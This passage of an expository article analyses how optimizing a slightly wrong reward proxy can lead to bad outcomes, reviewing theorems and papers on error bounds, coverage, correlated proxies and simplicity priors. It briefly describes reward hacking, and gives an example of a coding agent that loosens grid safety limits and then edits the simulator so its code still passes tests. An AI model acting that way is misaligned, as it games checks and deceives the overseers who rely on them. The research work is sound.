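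The theorem concerns errors that mix each state's true reward with its long-run value, meaning how much reward the agent can expect after reaching it. For any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the agent gets the worst possible result if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. *M* and ε are chosen after the degree of mixing is fixed. In any one of these environments, a small enough degree of mixing doesn't change what the agent does, because going round beats the alternatives by a definite margin.

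This error could plausibly arise when an assistant learns rewards from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, the assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from choices can treat means as ends in this way. The learned reward is then too high for states that people value as steps toward something else. If such a state is easy to stay in but unpleasant in itself, and the goal beyond it is hard to reach often, the agent may stay in that state instead of pursuing the goal.

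### Wrong weights in experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared wrong weights with other errors in the rewards used to train agents. They built nine faulty proxies for the true objectives of four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to Covid, playing the Atari game Riverraid and dosing insulin. Four proxies included the right concerns but gave them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. The other five measured something different from the true objective or measured it in only part of the world. For example, one replaced the average commute with the average speed of the cars, and another ignored the political cost of Covid restrictions.

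Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks and recorded whether true reward fell as the agents became more capable. True reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, the one that underpenalized lane changes, and for four of the five others. This fits the simple models, in which wrong weights usually do less harm than missing or substituted features. But nine proxies, all designed by the researchers, are a small sample, and another set could have had weights that were further off.

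The result also depends on how hard the agents optimize. One proxy in the harmless group put too little weight on smooth movement in Riverraid. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on this proxy for longer, the proxy and true rewards moved together at first, and then the true reward fell.

### The worst tradeoff proxy

Cross and colleagues ask how bad a tradeoff proxy can be when there is no limit on how wrong its rates are. They assume that true value is continuous and rises with every feature, and that the set of possible states is bounded. The frontier consists of the states, including limits of possible states, where no feature can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that every state on the frontier is the unique highest-scoring state under some tradeoff proxy. A tradeoff proxy can therefore bring true value down to a given level or lower exactly when some state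 on the frontier has a true value that low.

For any chosen frontier state, the proof constructs a proxy that scores that state highest. With two features, the construction starts with an L-shaped curve with its corner at the chosen state, one arm running up and the other to the right. No possible state lies in the region between the arms, since it would have more of one feature and no less of the other than the chosen state. Cross and colleagues open the arms slightly, so that the curve slopes downward throughout but still touches the possible states only at its corner. They then build a function that rises with both features and has this curve as one of its contours. Every other possible state lies below this contour and so scores lower than the chosen state.

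Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant, with an objective that depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. At one end of this tradeoff, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is as low as it can go. Some proxy that increases with both features is highest at that end.

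A tradeoff proxy still keeps the optimizer on the frontier, which limits the damage. In the example of happiness and beauty, the worst frontier states are the two corners, worth 4.25, so no tradeoff proxy of any shape can lose more than 36 percent. A tradeoff proxy can reach the lowest possible value only if some possible state is better than each other state on at least one feature and worse on at least one. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". The restriction does not apply to the product of *x* and *y*, which breaks their assumption that more of a feature always helps, because more happiness adds nothing when there is no beauty.

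The theorem is a worst-case result because it supplies one proxy for each frontier state without specifying how likely each proxy is. The proxy must respond to the same features as the true value function, in the same direction, but need not otherwise be close to it. In the happiness and beauty example, the theorem holds whether *d* ranges evenly from −1 to 1 or stays within 0.1 of zero. One proxy in ten sacrifices a feature completely in the first case, while no proxy loses more than about 0.2 percent in the second.

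A simplicity prior, a natural way to assign the missing weights, does not by itself determine the probability of catastrophe. Such a prior makes a value function more probable the shorter the program that produces it, but *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post about the same research, shows that the result depends on the programming language. Someone can bring the probability of catastrophe as close to 1 as they like by designing a language that reserves almost all its short programs for a single catastrophic proxy, or as close to 0 as they like by reserving them for a harmless one. Both languages can still express every computable value function. Estimating the probability of catastrophe therefore requires an assumption about which functions a particular training process tends to produce, and calling those functions "simple" does not supply one.

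## Does a close approximation of human values guarantee a good result?

A 1 percent mistake in a weight lost almost none of the value with one proxy and all of it with another. A small change to a formula can greatly change its scores, so it helps to measure an error by the scores. A proxy's uniform error is the largest gap between its score and the true value at any state. If the uniform error is small enough, the state with the highest proxy score is nearly as good as the best state, however hard the optimizer searches and whatever people value.

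### Within twice the error

Let *V* be the true value function, *U* the proxy and *e* the uniform error. Call the state with the highest true value "best" and the state with the highest proxy score "pick". Then:

1. *V*(pick) ≥ *U*(pick) − *e*, because the proxy overrates no state by more than *e*.
2. *U*(pick) ≥ *U*(best), because the optimizer chose the state with the highest proxy score.
3. *U*(best) ≥ *V*(best) − *e*, because the proxy underrates no state by more than *e*.

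Together these lines give *V*(pick) ≥ *V*(best) − 2*e*, so the regret is at most 2*e*.

The factor of 2 allows for two errors in opposite directions. Suppose the best state is worth 10, a second state is worth 8.2, and the proxy can be wrong by 1. If the proxy scores the best state at 9 and the second at 9.2, the optimizer picks the second and loses 1.8. Only the errors at these two states matter, but nobody knows in advance which state an optimizer will pick, so the bound requires a small error at every state.

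Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any choices, so a proxy that rates every state 1,000 points too high does no harm. The comparison is fair only after such shifts are removed.

The bound explains why the two 1 percent mistakes had such different effects. True value was *x* times *y*, with *x* + *y* ≤ 10, and the best state was worth 25. The proxy *x*^1.01 times *y* never differs from true value by more than about 0.44, so optimizing it cannot lose more than 0.88, or 3.5 percent of 25, and actually loses far less. The proxy 1.01*x* + *y* must be rescaled before it can be compared with true value. Multiplied by 5 and lowered by 25, it nearly matches true value around the best state, but it scores the worthless corner (10, 0) at 25.5. Optimizing this proxy loses all 25 points, so its uniform error must be at least 12.5 however it is rescaled, as long as true value is left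 unchanged.

### Decisions over time

Most agents make a series of decisions and collect some reward at each step. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves the bound for this case. The proof uses discounting, which weights the first step's reward by 1, the second by γ, the third by γ², and so on, for some γ below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

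Suppose the proxy reward is within *e* of the true reward for every action in every situation. Then for any policy (a rule for choosing actions), the discounted total under the proxy is within *e*/(1 − γ) of the true total. The three lines above, applied to policies instead of states, show that the best policy under the proxy has a true total at most 2*e*/(1 − γ) below that of the truly best policy, which is equivalent to a loss of at most 2*e* per step.

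The paper applies the bound in its learning method, which adds a tiny random amount to every reward so that exactly one policy is very likely to be best. With *n* observations of each action in each situation, the random amounts are at most 1/(2*n*²). Since γ is 1 − 1/*n*, the noise reduces total reward by at most 1/*n*.

A loss of 2*e* per step is small only if the agent could earn much more than that per step. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the proxy was wrong by 11, so the bound allows a loss of 22 per step, while the agent could average at most 9.8.

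### Armstrong's argument

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in *On the fragility of values* (2011). He agreed that values are complex, and that anything lost while defining them "might doom us all". But he argued that values are reasonably robust once they are inside a value function.

In one toy model, true value depends on a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, each scored at zero or above. True value is the minimum of these scores, so a good world needs every component. Suppose someone writes down the same function but leaves out autonomy. An optimizer given this proxy has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so true value is zero and the world is terrible.

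Suppose the components can add up to at most 5,000. In the best world each of them is 50, so the world is worth 50. An optimizer whose proxy omits autonomy reduces autonomy to zero and gives the other components about 50.5 each. Its proxy score rises by about half a point, but the world's value falls to zero.

The faulty definition has ninety-nine of its hundred terms right, so it looks nearly correct when written out. But the value it gives to the world the optimizer chooses is wrong by 50.5, slightly more than the best world is worth. Armstrong concludes that the faulty and correct value functions are far apart in the space of value functions, so the disaster is no evidence that small distances in that space are dangerous.

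He then considers an error that really is small in that space. Let *W* be any function whose scores lie between 0 and 1, and suppose an AI maximizes *V* + *W* instead of *V*. Because the AI prefers its pick to the best state,

*V*(pick) + *W*(pick) ≥ *V*(best) + *W*(best)

The values of *W* at the two states differ by at most 1, so the AI loses at most one unit of true value. The same bound holds when it chooses between gambles, because the average of *W* over any gamble also lies between 0 and 1. It holds whatever *W* rewards, even paperclips or cruelty. If one unit is a small loss, Armstrong writes, the resulting world will be good.

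A commenter on the post thought the function without autonomy still seemed much closer to human values than a paperclip maximizer's function. It is closer when the functions are described in words, but by uniform error the two are about equally far from human values, since each gives its highest score to a world worth nothing.

Another commenter doubted that forgetting autonomy would matter, because people might produce it anyway while pursuing other goals, just as the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximize it. A reply pointed out that such by-products are rare, since people mass-produce only a few of all the molecules that could exist. The bound is consistent with either view. If autonomy accompanied the other ninety-nine components in every world the optimizer could reach, it would never be the lowest of the hundred. The faulty function would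 then agree with the true one in all those worlds, and leaving autonomy out would be harmless.

### What one unit is worth

Armstrong's conclusion depends on his assumption that one unit is a small amount. Value functions of the kind economists use to rank gambles have no natural unit, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves every choice the same. If *V* runs from 0 to 1,000, maximizing *V* + *W* instead of *V* lowers *V* by at most a thousandth of its range. But if *V* runs from 0 to 1, adding a function *W* that gives 1 to the worst state and 0 to all the others gives the worst state the same total score as the best.

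Cross and colleagues deal with this by fixing the scale. In one of their models, 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best. In another, every value function must reach both 0 and 1 somewhere in the world. The second model tightens the uniform bound on regret from 2*e* to *e*, because the state that scores highest on the proxy has a proxy score of 1 and therefore a true value of at least 1 − *e*. Optimizing a proxy that is wrong by no more than 0.3 anywhere would then yield at least 70 percent of the achievable value. A proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if it is wrong by the full length of the scale at that state.

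A scale that runs between extremes can make important differences look tiny. Suppose 0 stands for a galaxy full of torture and 1 for a galaxy full of bliss, and a thriving Earth scores only 0.001 more than an empty universe. A proxy that is never off by more than 0.001 would be extremely accurate on this scale, but an optimizer that follows it and can affect only the Earth might still empty the planet. The error needs to be small compared with the differences in value between the futures the optimizer can reach.

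It is also possible to avoid units by limiting the error as a proportion. Suppose true value is never negative and the proxy is always within 10 percent of it. Then

*V*(pick) ≥ *U*(pick)/1.1 ≥ *U*(best)/1.1 ≥ 0.9 × *V*(best)/1.1

which is about 82 percent of the best value, whatever the scale. This condition is stricter than it sounds. Ten percent of zero is zero, so the proxy must score every worthless state at exactly zero. A universe that contains only paperclips must get no credit at all, however many there are.

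### Which states the bound covers

The bound also requires the error to be small at every state the optimizer can choose, including states nobody has ever seen. Suppose the true benefit of a dose *d* of some medicine is 10*d* − *d*². A doctor who has seen only doses between 0 and 1 might use the simpler rule 10*d*, which is never wrong by more than 1 over that range. An optimizer using this rule picks a dose of 1 if it must stay within the range, and that is the best dose available. If it can go up to 20, it picks 20, where the predicted benefit is 200 and the true benefit is −200.

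Armstrong assumes that *W* is bounded everywhere. Some real errors are bounded in this way, such as rounding inside a computer or random noise that engineers add on purpose. Errors that come from forgetting a value, or from fitting a rule to a limited range of experience, are not. So Armstrong's argument is correct, but anyone who applies it still has the hard task of showing that the error is bounded.

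A limit on uniform error would be an excellent safety test if anyone could carry it out, because tightening the limit excludes the worst proxies. But uniform error depends on every state, and changing the score of a single state can raise it from 0 to 1. Engineers who have checked a billion states therefore know nothing about the next one unless they assume something about how scores vary between states.

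### One wrong state

In practice, tests can limit how often a proxy is wrong. Cross and colleagues first study a world with finitely many states and scores between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if it disagrees with true value on at most a fraction β of the states.

Suppose that no state has a perfect true value of 1 and that the states are not all equally good. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy, one that leads every optimizer to the lowest possible value, can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, meaning that the test tolerates at least one wrong state. They construct such a proxy by copying the true value function and changing the worst state's score to 1. If the test tolerates no wrong states, only the true value function passes.

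The railway junction with two switches is a case of this theorem:

| Setting of the switches | True value | Proxy score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy scores only three of the four settings correctly. The number of settings doubles with each added switch, so a junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. A proxy that is wrong about only one of them scores 99.9999 percent of them correctly. If that one error gives the worst setting the top score, the optimizer still chooses the worst setting.

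Perfect states offer some protection against catastrophic proxies. Cross and colleagues show that if true value takes at least three different levels and some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. If a perfect state kept its score of 1, it would tie for the highest score, and some optimizers would choose it. With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 51, so a test that allows errors on at most 5 percent of states excludes every catastrophic proxy.

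This protection depends on the ceiling of 1. If a proxy could give the worst state a score of 2, one mistake would again be enough to cause a catastrophe. The protection also depends on the strict definition of a catastrophe, which requires every optimizer to end up in the worst state. A proxy that ties the crash with the fifty perfect states is not catastrophic by that definition, but an optimizer that breaks the tie by choosing the crash will still crash the trains.

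### A thin spike

The protection disappears in the continuous model that Cross and colleagues study next. A state is now a list of *n* numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous, with no sudden jumps, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. To test a proxy, researchers sample states from some distribution spread over the space. The proxy passes if the probability that it is wrong by more than α is less than β.

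Cross and colleagues prove that for every true value function, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes. They build it as follows:

1. Start with the true value function and trim its extremes slightly, so that scores near 1 come down a little and scores near 0 go up a little. The trimming changes no score by more than half of α, so the test does not count it as an error. No state now has a score of 1.
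2. Choose a state where true value is 0. Raise its proxy score to 1 and let the scores slope back down to their trimmed values within a small distance. This makes a narrow spike.
3. Make a similar spike downward at some other state, so that the proxy still reaches 0 as the model requires.
4. Narrow both spikes until the probability that a sampled state falls in either one is less than β.

The tip of the upward spike is now the only state with a score of 1, so a powerful enough optimizer ends up there, where the true value is 0.

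Calling the spikes "thin" is a little misleading when the world has many dimensions. In a ten-dimensional world, a spike that is 0.1 wide in every direction takes up less than one ten-billionth of the space. Researchers who sampled a million states uniformly at random would have less than a one in 5,000 chance of landing in either spike. An optimizer doesn't have this problem, because it follows the scores upward instead of sampling at random.

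If the gap between the functions changes gradually, it can't have narrow spikes. Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.25 between any two states that differ by at most 0.025 in every coordinate. In one dimension, researchers could test 20 evenly spaced states and know that no gap anywhere exceeds the largest one they measured by more than 0.25. In ten dimensions, the same guarantee requires 20^10 tests, or about ten trillion. The real world has many more than ten dimensions, so smoothness helps in practice only if value depends on a few of them or varies in some simple way.

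Testing the worst state directly gives only limited protection. If researchers sample only that state, and it is the only one worth 0, no proxy that passes can be totally catastrophic. But Cross and colleagues point out that such a proxy can still lead to states arbitrarily close to the worst, because it can spike right beside the tested state.

They call the proxy in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect that with a strong test the most natural proxies will be well aligned.

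### Average error and the states an optimizer reaches

People who fit a function to data usually minimize its average error, the gap between proxy and true value averaged over some distribution of states. A small average error does not rule out a bad result, as Armstrong's forgotten component shows. Suppose each of the hundred components takes an independent random value between 0 and 100. The function without autonomy then gives exactly the right score unless autonomy is the lowest of the hundred, which happens one time in a hundred, so its average error is about 0.01 points. But if an optimizer can choose how to divide 5,000 points among the components, the same function leads it to give autonomy nothing, and the resulting world has a true value of zero.

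A low average error limits the harm if the optimizer stays close to the distribution the error was averaged over. Suppose no state is more than *C* times as likely under the optimizer as it was in the data. Each state's contribution to the average error then grows by at most a factor of *C*, so the average error under the optimizer is at most *C* times the average error in the data.

At the railway junction, suppose that both trains crash in 0.1 percent of the data. The proxy is off by 1.0 on the crash and correct everywhere else, so its average error is 0.001. A system that always crashes the trains makes the crash 1,000 times as likely as it is in the data. Multiplying 0.001 by 1,000 gives 1.0, which is the proxy's error on the crash.

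Many training methods minimize the average squared error instead. If that average is ε, the average error over the states the optimizer reaches is at most √(*C*ε). For example, an ε of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is then 0.1 if *C* is 100, but if *C* is 10,000 it is 1, which no longer rules out the worst possible result. To bound the regret, the data must also include the best state often enough. Otherwise the proxy could badly underrate that state with little effect on the average squared error.

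Researchers call this requirement coverage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study it in a setting close to how companies train language models. The data consist of prompts, several responses to each prompt, and a numerical rating for each response. A learner fits a function to the ratings and picks the response with the highest predicted rating. Lee and colleagues prove limits on the function's prediction error, but they can turn these into limits on regret only if the data cover the relevant responses.

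Lee and colleagues also show that an average error can exaggerate the danger. A function that rates every response to a difficult prompt 5 points too low has a large error, but it still picks the same response. Only errors in the rating differences between responses to the same prompt can change which one it picks. They therefore compare a method that fits the ratings with one that fits these differences, in a case where the function being fitted cannot represent the part of the ratings that depends only on the prompt. With enough prompts, the method that fits ratings still has positive regret with high probability, while the method that fits differences has zero regret with a probability that approaches one.

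Fitting the ratings and fitting differences both minimize an average squared error on the same data, but they average different errors, and neither method is better in every case. In simulations, fitting the ratings gave lower regret when nothing in the ratings depended on the prompt alone and the data contained few informative comparisons. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each, using three existing reward models in turn as the source of the true ratings. With 512 rated responses per training prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 percent.

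People also judge proxies by correlation, which is another average and has the same weakness. Suppose that at the junction both trains go straight 90 percent of the time, crash 0.1 percent of the time, and split the remainder evenly between the two needless turns. The correlation between the faulty proxy and true value is then 0.96.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true one over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Optimizing the proxy can break the correlation and make the agent perform worse than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, calls that outcome reward hacking. Both papers address it by penalizing the agent for moving away from the base policy.

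The reasoning behind the penalty is short. Let *r* be the correlation, and measure all improvements in standard deviations under the base policy. True value splits into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). Moving to a new distribution of states can change its average by at most that amount times √χ², where χ² measures how different the new distribution is from the old. (For each state, divide the new probability by the old one, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the old distribution.) Therefore

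improvement in true value ≥ *r* × (improvement in proxy) − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²

If the system at the junction always sends both trains straight, it stays close to the base distribution (√χ² is 1/3). The formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 0.3. If the system always crashes the trains, √χ² is about 31.6. The proxy score rises, but true value falls by 7.33 standard deviations, close to the formula's limit of 7.34. A system that maximizes the right-hand side of the formula instead of the proxy alone sends both trains straight.

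The formula guarantees an improvement over the base policy, but not a result close to the best state. Suppose both trains could safely turn and this setting really were worth 1.0. The proxy would then be exactly right, and with a correlation of 1 the formula would impose no penalty. But designers who knew only that the correlation was at least 0.96 would have to set the penalty for 0.96. That penalty would keep the system away from the best setting because the base policy almost never tried it.

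## Over which set of errors would most be disastrous?

Whether a nearly correct proxy is safe depends on what "nearly correct" means. A proxy whose error is small in every state cannot do much harm, but one that is right about every state except one can lead to the worst state of all. John Wentworth raised this difficulty in the discussion of Grace's essay, where he replied to her doubts about small errors by pointing out that nobody had defined the distance between a description of human values and the truth. Two value functions that look alike to a person may be far apart in the concepts an AI uses, and the reverse can also happen. He thought the central problem was that "we don't even know what the relevant distance metric is", and added that value is fragile under many mathematically simple metrics.

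Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, reviewed the discussion about a year later and argued that a distance was not enough. He described fragility as how much the final outcome changes when someone perturbs the values that shape it. This depends on both the perturbations and what happens to the perturbed values afterward. An agent might maximize them, for example, or a quantilizer might pick at random from the top few percent of its options as ranked by those values. Two people can therefore agree about distance and still disagree about fragility if one imagines a single maximizer taking over quickly and the other imagines many AI systems whose owners keep correcting them.

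Wentworth wanted to keep the details of particular AI scenarios out of the question so that people could answer it once and reuse the answer. He proposed asking which sets or densities of perturbations make value fragile. Each scenario would then supply its own set or density. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant distance might depend on which things that AI treats as similar. If many companies run AI systems, two outcomes might count as close when they are equally profitable. Limits on what an AI can do would become constraints on the states it can reach. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind, though he had not decided whether there were good theorems to find.

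Only a density can support a claim about "most" errors, because a distance by itself assigns no weights.

### Independent errors

Under the simplest density, errors at different states are unrelated. Suppose a world has a million states, each worth between 0 and 1, and a proxy scores all but 1,000 of them correctly. Those 1,000 are chosen at random, and each gets a random score between 0 and 1, independent of its true value.

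If the best state is worth 0.9, the probability that none of the 1,000 random scores exceeds 0.9 is 0.9^1000, or less than one in 10^45. The optimizer will therefore almost certainly pick a wrongly scored state. Because the wrongly scored states were chosen at random, the expected true value of its pick is the average over all million states. If nearly all states are worthless, that average is close to zero, even though the proxy is right about 99.9 percent of them. Carlsmith's sketch of an argument for value fragility, in which the optimizer ends up at a random point in the space, is exactly right in this case.

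If the best state is worth 1, no random score can beat it. The optimizer then picks that state unless it is one of the 1,000 randomly scored states, which happens one time in a thousand, so the same kind of error is almost always harmless.

Between these cases, the result depends on the number of wrongly scored states multiplied by the gap between the best state's value and the top of the scale. With 1,000 wrong scores, a wrongly scored state is picked about 63 percent of the time if the best state is worth 0.999, and about 10 percent of the time if it is worth 0.9999. If the best state is worth 0.9, seven wrong scores in the million make a bad pick more likely than not. At the same error rate, a bad pick is more likely in a larger world. With a billion states, one in a thousand of them wrongly scored, the best state must be within a millionth of the top of the scale to have an even chance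 of being picked.

These results rely on the errors being unrelated, which is rarely true of a function that someone has written or learned. Two school timetables that differ by one minute will usually get similar scores, so a proxy that is wrong about one will usually be wrong about the other. Suppose that the 1,000 wrongly scored states form 10 clusters of 100, and that all the states in a cluster share one random score. The proxy then has only 10 chances to beat 0.9, and at least one succeeds 65 percent of the time. If all 1,000 states form a single cluster, the figure falls to 10 percent, even though the share of wrong scores is the same.

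The example also supports Turner's point about the optimizer. If errors are again unrelated and true values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, an agent that takes the highest-scoring state gets a value of 0.45 on average. With the same errors and reachable states, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent of states gets about 0.89, because only about one in ninety of those states has a wrong score.

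### How much a designer would have to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat human values as the uncertain quantity instead of choosing a distribution over errors. They calculate how much a designer must tell an agent about those values for optimization to give an acceptable result.

In their model, an outcome is a whole course of events, such as every prompt, data file and log that a coding agent ever sees. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer must choose a proxy reward before learning which outcomes the environment makes possible. The agent then learns how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

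Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent chooses its actions while knowing nothing about the environment or human values. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a very capable agent knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function that has nothing to do with human values. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world into something people would not recognize. They assume that the second kind of ignorance gives a much worse result than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two.

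One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is to have few power outages and pass simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so the code still passes. Designers can usually correct a failure like this once they identify it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

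Their main theorem has three important assumptions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.
- What people value is independent of what turns out to be possible.
- Apart from what it reflects about human values, the proxy contains no information about the environment.

The theorem also uses a quantity called attainability, the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. This probability is averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Let *p* be the attainability of the easiest outcome to reach. Let *t* be the threshold for catastrophe, and let *q* be the true reward that an optimizer with uninformed goals gets on average, plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected true reward is at least *t*, then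 the proxy must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about human values, where

*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*q*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*))

Marklund and colleagues explain the division by *p* with a toy case. Suppose *p* is one in a billion and every outcome gets one of a billion labels at random. The environment then picks one label, and only outcomes with that label are possible. The designer doesn't know which label it will be, so for a large share of the labels, the highest-scoring outcome with that label must be good. Because the rewards are independent, information about outcomes with one label doesn't help with the others. Each label requires about *D* bits, so the total is on the order of *D*/*p* bits.

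With a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed value *q* of 0.001, *D* is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, any proxy with less information than this leads to a worthless outcome more than half the time. The result is therefore a counting claim over combinations of human values and environments.

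### Is half a gigabyte too much?

Half a gigabyte is a small amount of data, but all of it must be information about what people value. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer relying on such choices would need at least 4 billion of them. At ten seconds each, that is about 11 million hours, or 5,500 years of full-time work. A large company or a government could pay for this, but it might still not be enough, since the theorem gives a minimum.

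Marklund and colleagues assume a much larger figure. For the coding agent, they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would have to specify perhaps millions or billions of them. They conclude that "millions or billions of terabytes" would be prohibitive.

The two estimates differ because they assume different proportions of good outcomes. According to Marklund and colleagues, *D* is roughly the threshold times the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends only on the proportion of outcomes that are safe. If one in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits. It takes a terabyte only if about one in 2^(8 trillion) is safe, where 2^(8 trillion) is the number of possible terabyte-long records. In that case, changing almost any character in the agent's logs would turn a good future into a bad one. If only a thousand bits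 of the record determined whether the outcome was good, the designer would need about 500 bits for each possible outcome on the list, or a total of roughly 60 gigabytes.

Attainability affects the minimum much more than the threshold does. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 only about doubles the minimum, to one gigabyte. Lowering attainability from one in a billion to one in a trillion multiplies it by a thousand, and raising attainability to one in a million reduces it to half a megabyte. Because *p* refers to the easiest outcome to reach, the minimum falls to 4 bits if a capable agent could reliably bring about even one specific outcome. Marklund and colleagues have a good reason to think it could not, because an outcome is an entire record of future events and the agent controls only some of them.

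### Allowing the agent to generalize

The independence assumption rules out learning from examples. A designer who says that one quiet year on the grid is good tells the agent nothing about a quiet year that differs by one log entry. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes are divided into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The agent knows the groups, so one example from a group teaches it about the rest. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the group that is easiest to reach, meaning the probability that the agent could bring about some outcome in it.

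Marklund and colleagues expect grouping outcomes to help very little. They consider an environment where each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the requirement is still half a gigabyte.

The requirement depends heavily on this assumption. If each outcome in a group instead had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, a group of a thousand would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a possible one, and the requirement would fall to half a megabyte. With a billion outcomes in each group, the chance would be 63 percent and the requirement about 6 bits.

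Which case is more realistic depends on what people regard as equally good. If a group contains only near-copies of one record, probably either all of them are possible or none are. But if it contains every record of a year in which the lights stayed on and nobody got hurt, a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them in most environments, whatever the weather and the demand for power. People seem to care about broad features like these and ignore most details, so the second theorem may require very little information. A low minimum means that this argument for catastrophe no longer applies, but it does not make the proxy safe.

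The other assumptions are also open to question. People formed their values in the world as it is, so their values are probably related to what is possible. A designer also need not settle everything in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the designer keep updating the proxy while watching the agent, and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In their toy case, a designer who could wait until the environment had picked a label would need to convey only about 4 bits instead of 4 billion.

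### Errors that favor simple functions

Random scores at scattered states poorly describe what neural networks learn. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that common architectures and training methods strongly favor simple functions, and that even networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions. A simplicity prior is therefore a more natural measure over proxies.

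Cross and colleagues consider this measure but do not use it, because the choice of programming language can push the probability of catastrophe close to 0 or 1. Formally, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A function's weight is the probability that the machine outputs it when fed random bits, so each extra bit in a program halves the program's contribution to that weight.

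*The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* gives the fuller explanation of the problem promised in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research. The explanation builds a biased machine from any universal machine and one catastrophic proxy that passes the researchers' test. The new machine reads the first ten bits of a program. If all ten are zeros, it runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. Otherwise it outputs the catastrophic proxy. Every program for the old machine still works with ten zeros added to the front, but a random program now yields the catastrophic proxy at least 1,023 times out of 1,024.

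The choice of machine matters much less in other settings, such as prediction. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), when an ideal predictor that favors simple explanations predicts a sequence generated by a program, it makes at most as many mistakes as the length of the shortest such program. Switching to the ten-bit machine raises this limit by only about ten mistakes, however long the sequence is. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, also notes that simplicity priors based on different machines converge as the data increase.

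Neither result carries over to choosing actions. AIXI is an idealized agent that predicts with a simplicity prior and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward does not fall too close to zero. AIXI does not explore enough to discover that its prior is wrong, so more time does not correct the bias.

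A catastrophic proxy is protected from evidence in the same way. At the railway junction, the faulty proxy is correct about every setting except the one that causes the crash. No amount of data about the other three settings would change the relative probability of the faulty proxy and the true value function. Data make different priors converge only where the data distinguish between the hypotheses.

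One response is to allow only natural machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine each be able to imitate the other with a short program. The ten-bit machine meets half of this requirement, since it needs only ten zeros to imitate the old machine. It fails the other half only if the catastrophic proxy takes a long program to describe on the reference machine. As the thesis points out, the same problem then arises in choosing the reference machine.

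Even with an ordinary programming language, a simplicity prior has mixed effects. It penalizes a proxy that copies the true value function but adds an exception for one terrible state, because the exception makes the program longer. If the exception adds 100 bits, the proxy gets about 2^100 times less weight than the true function. But the prior favors a proxy that leaves something out. For the medicine whose true benefit at dose *d* is 10*d* − *d*², the rule 10*d* is shorter and nearly right at low doses. If a test checks only those doses and tolerates small errors, a simplicity prior will favor the shorter rule, even though it rates harmful high doses as beneficial. The more complicated human values are, the more room there is for simpler functions that agree with them in every case that has been checked.

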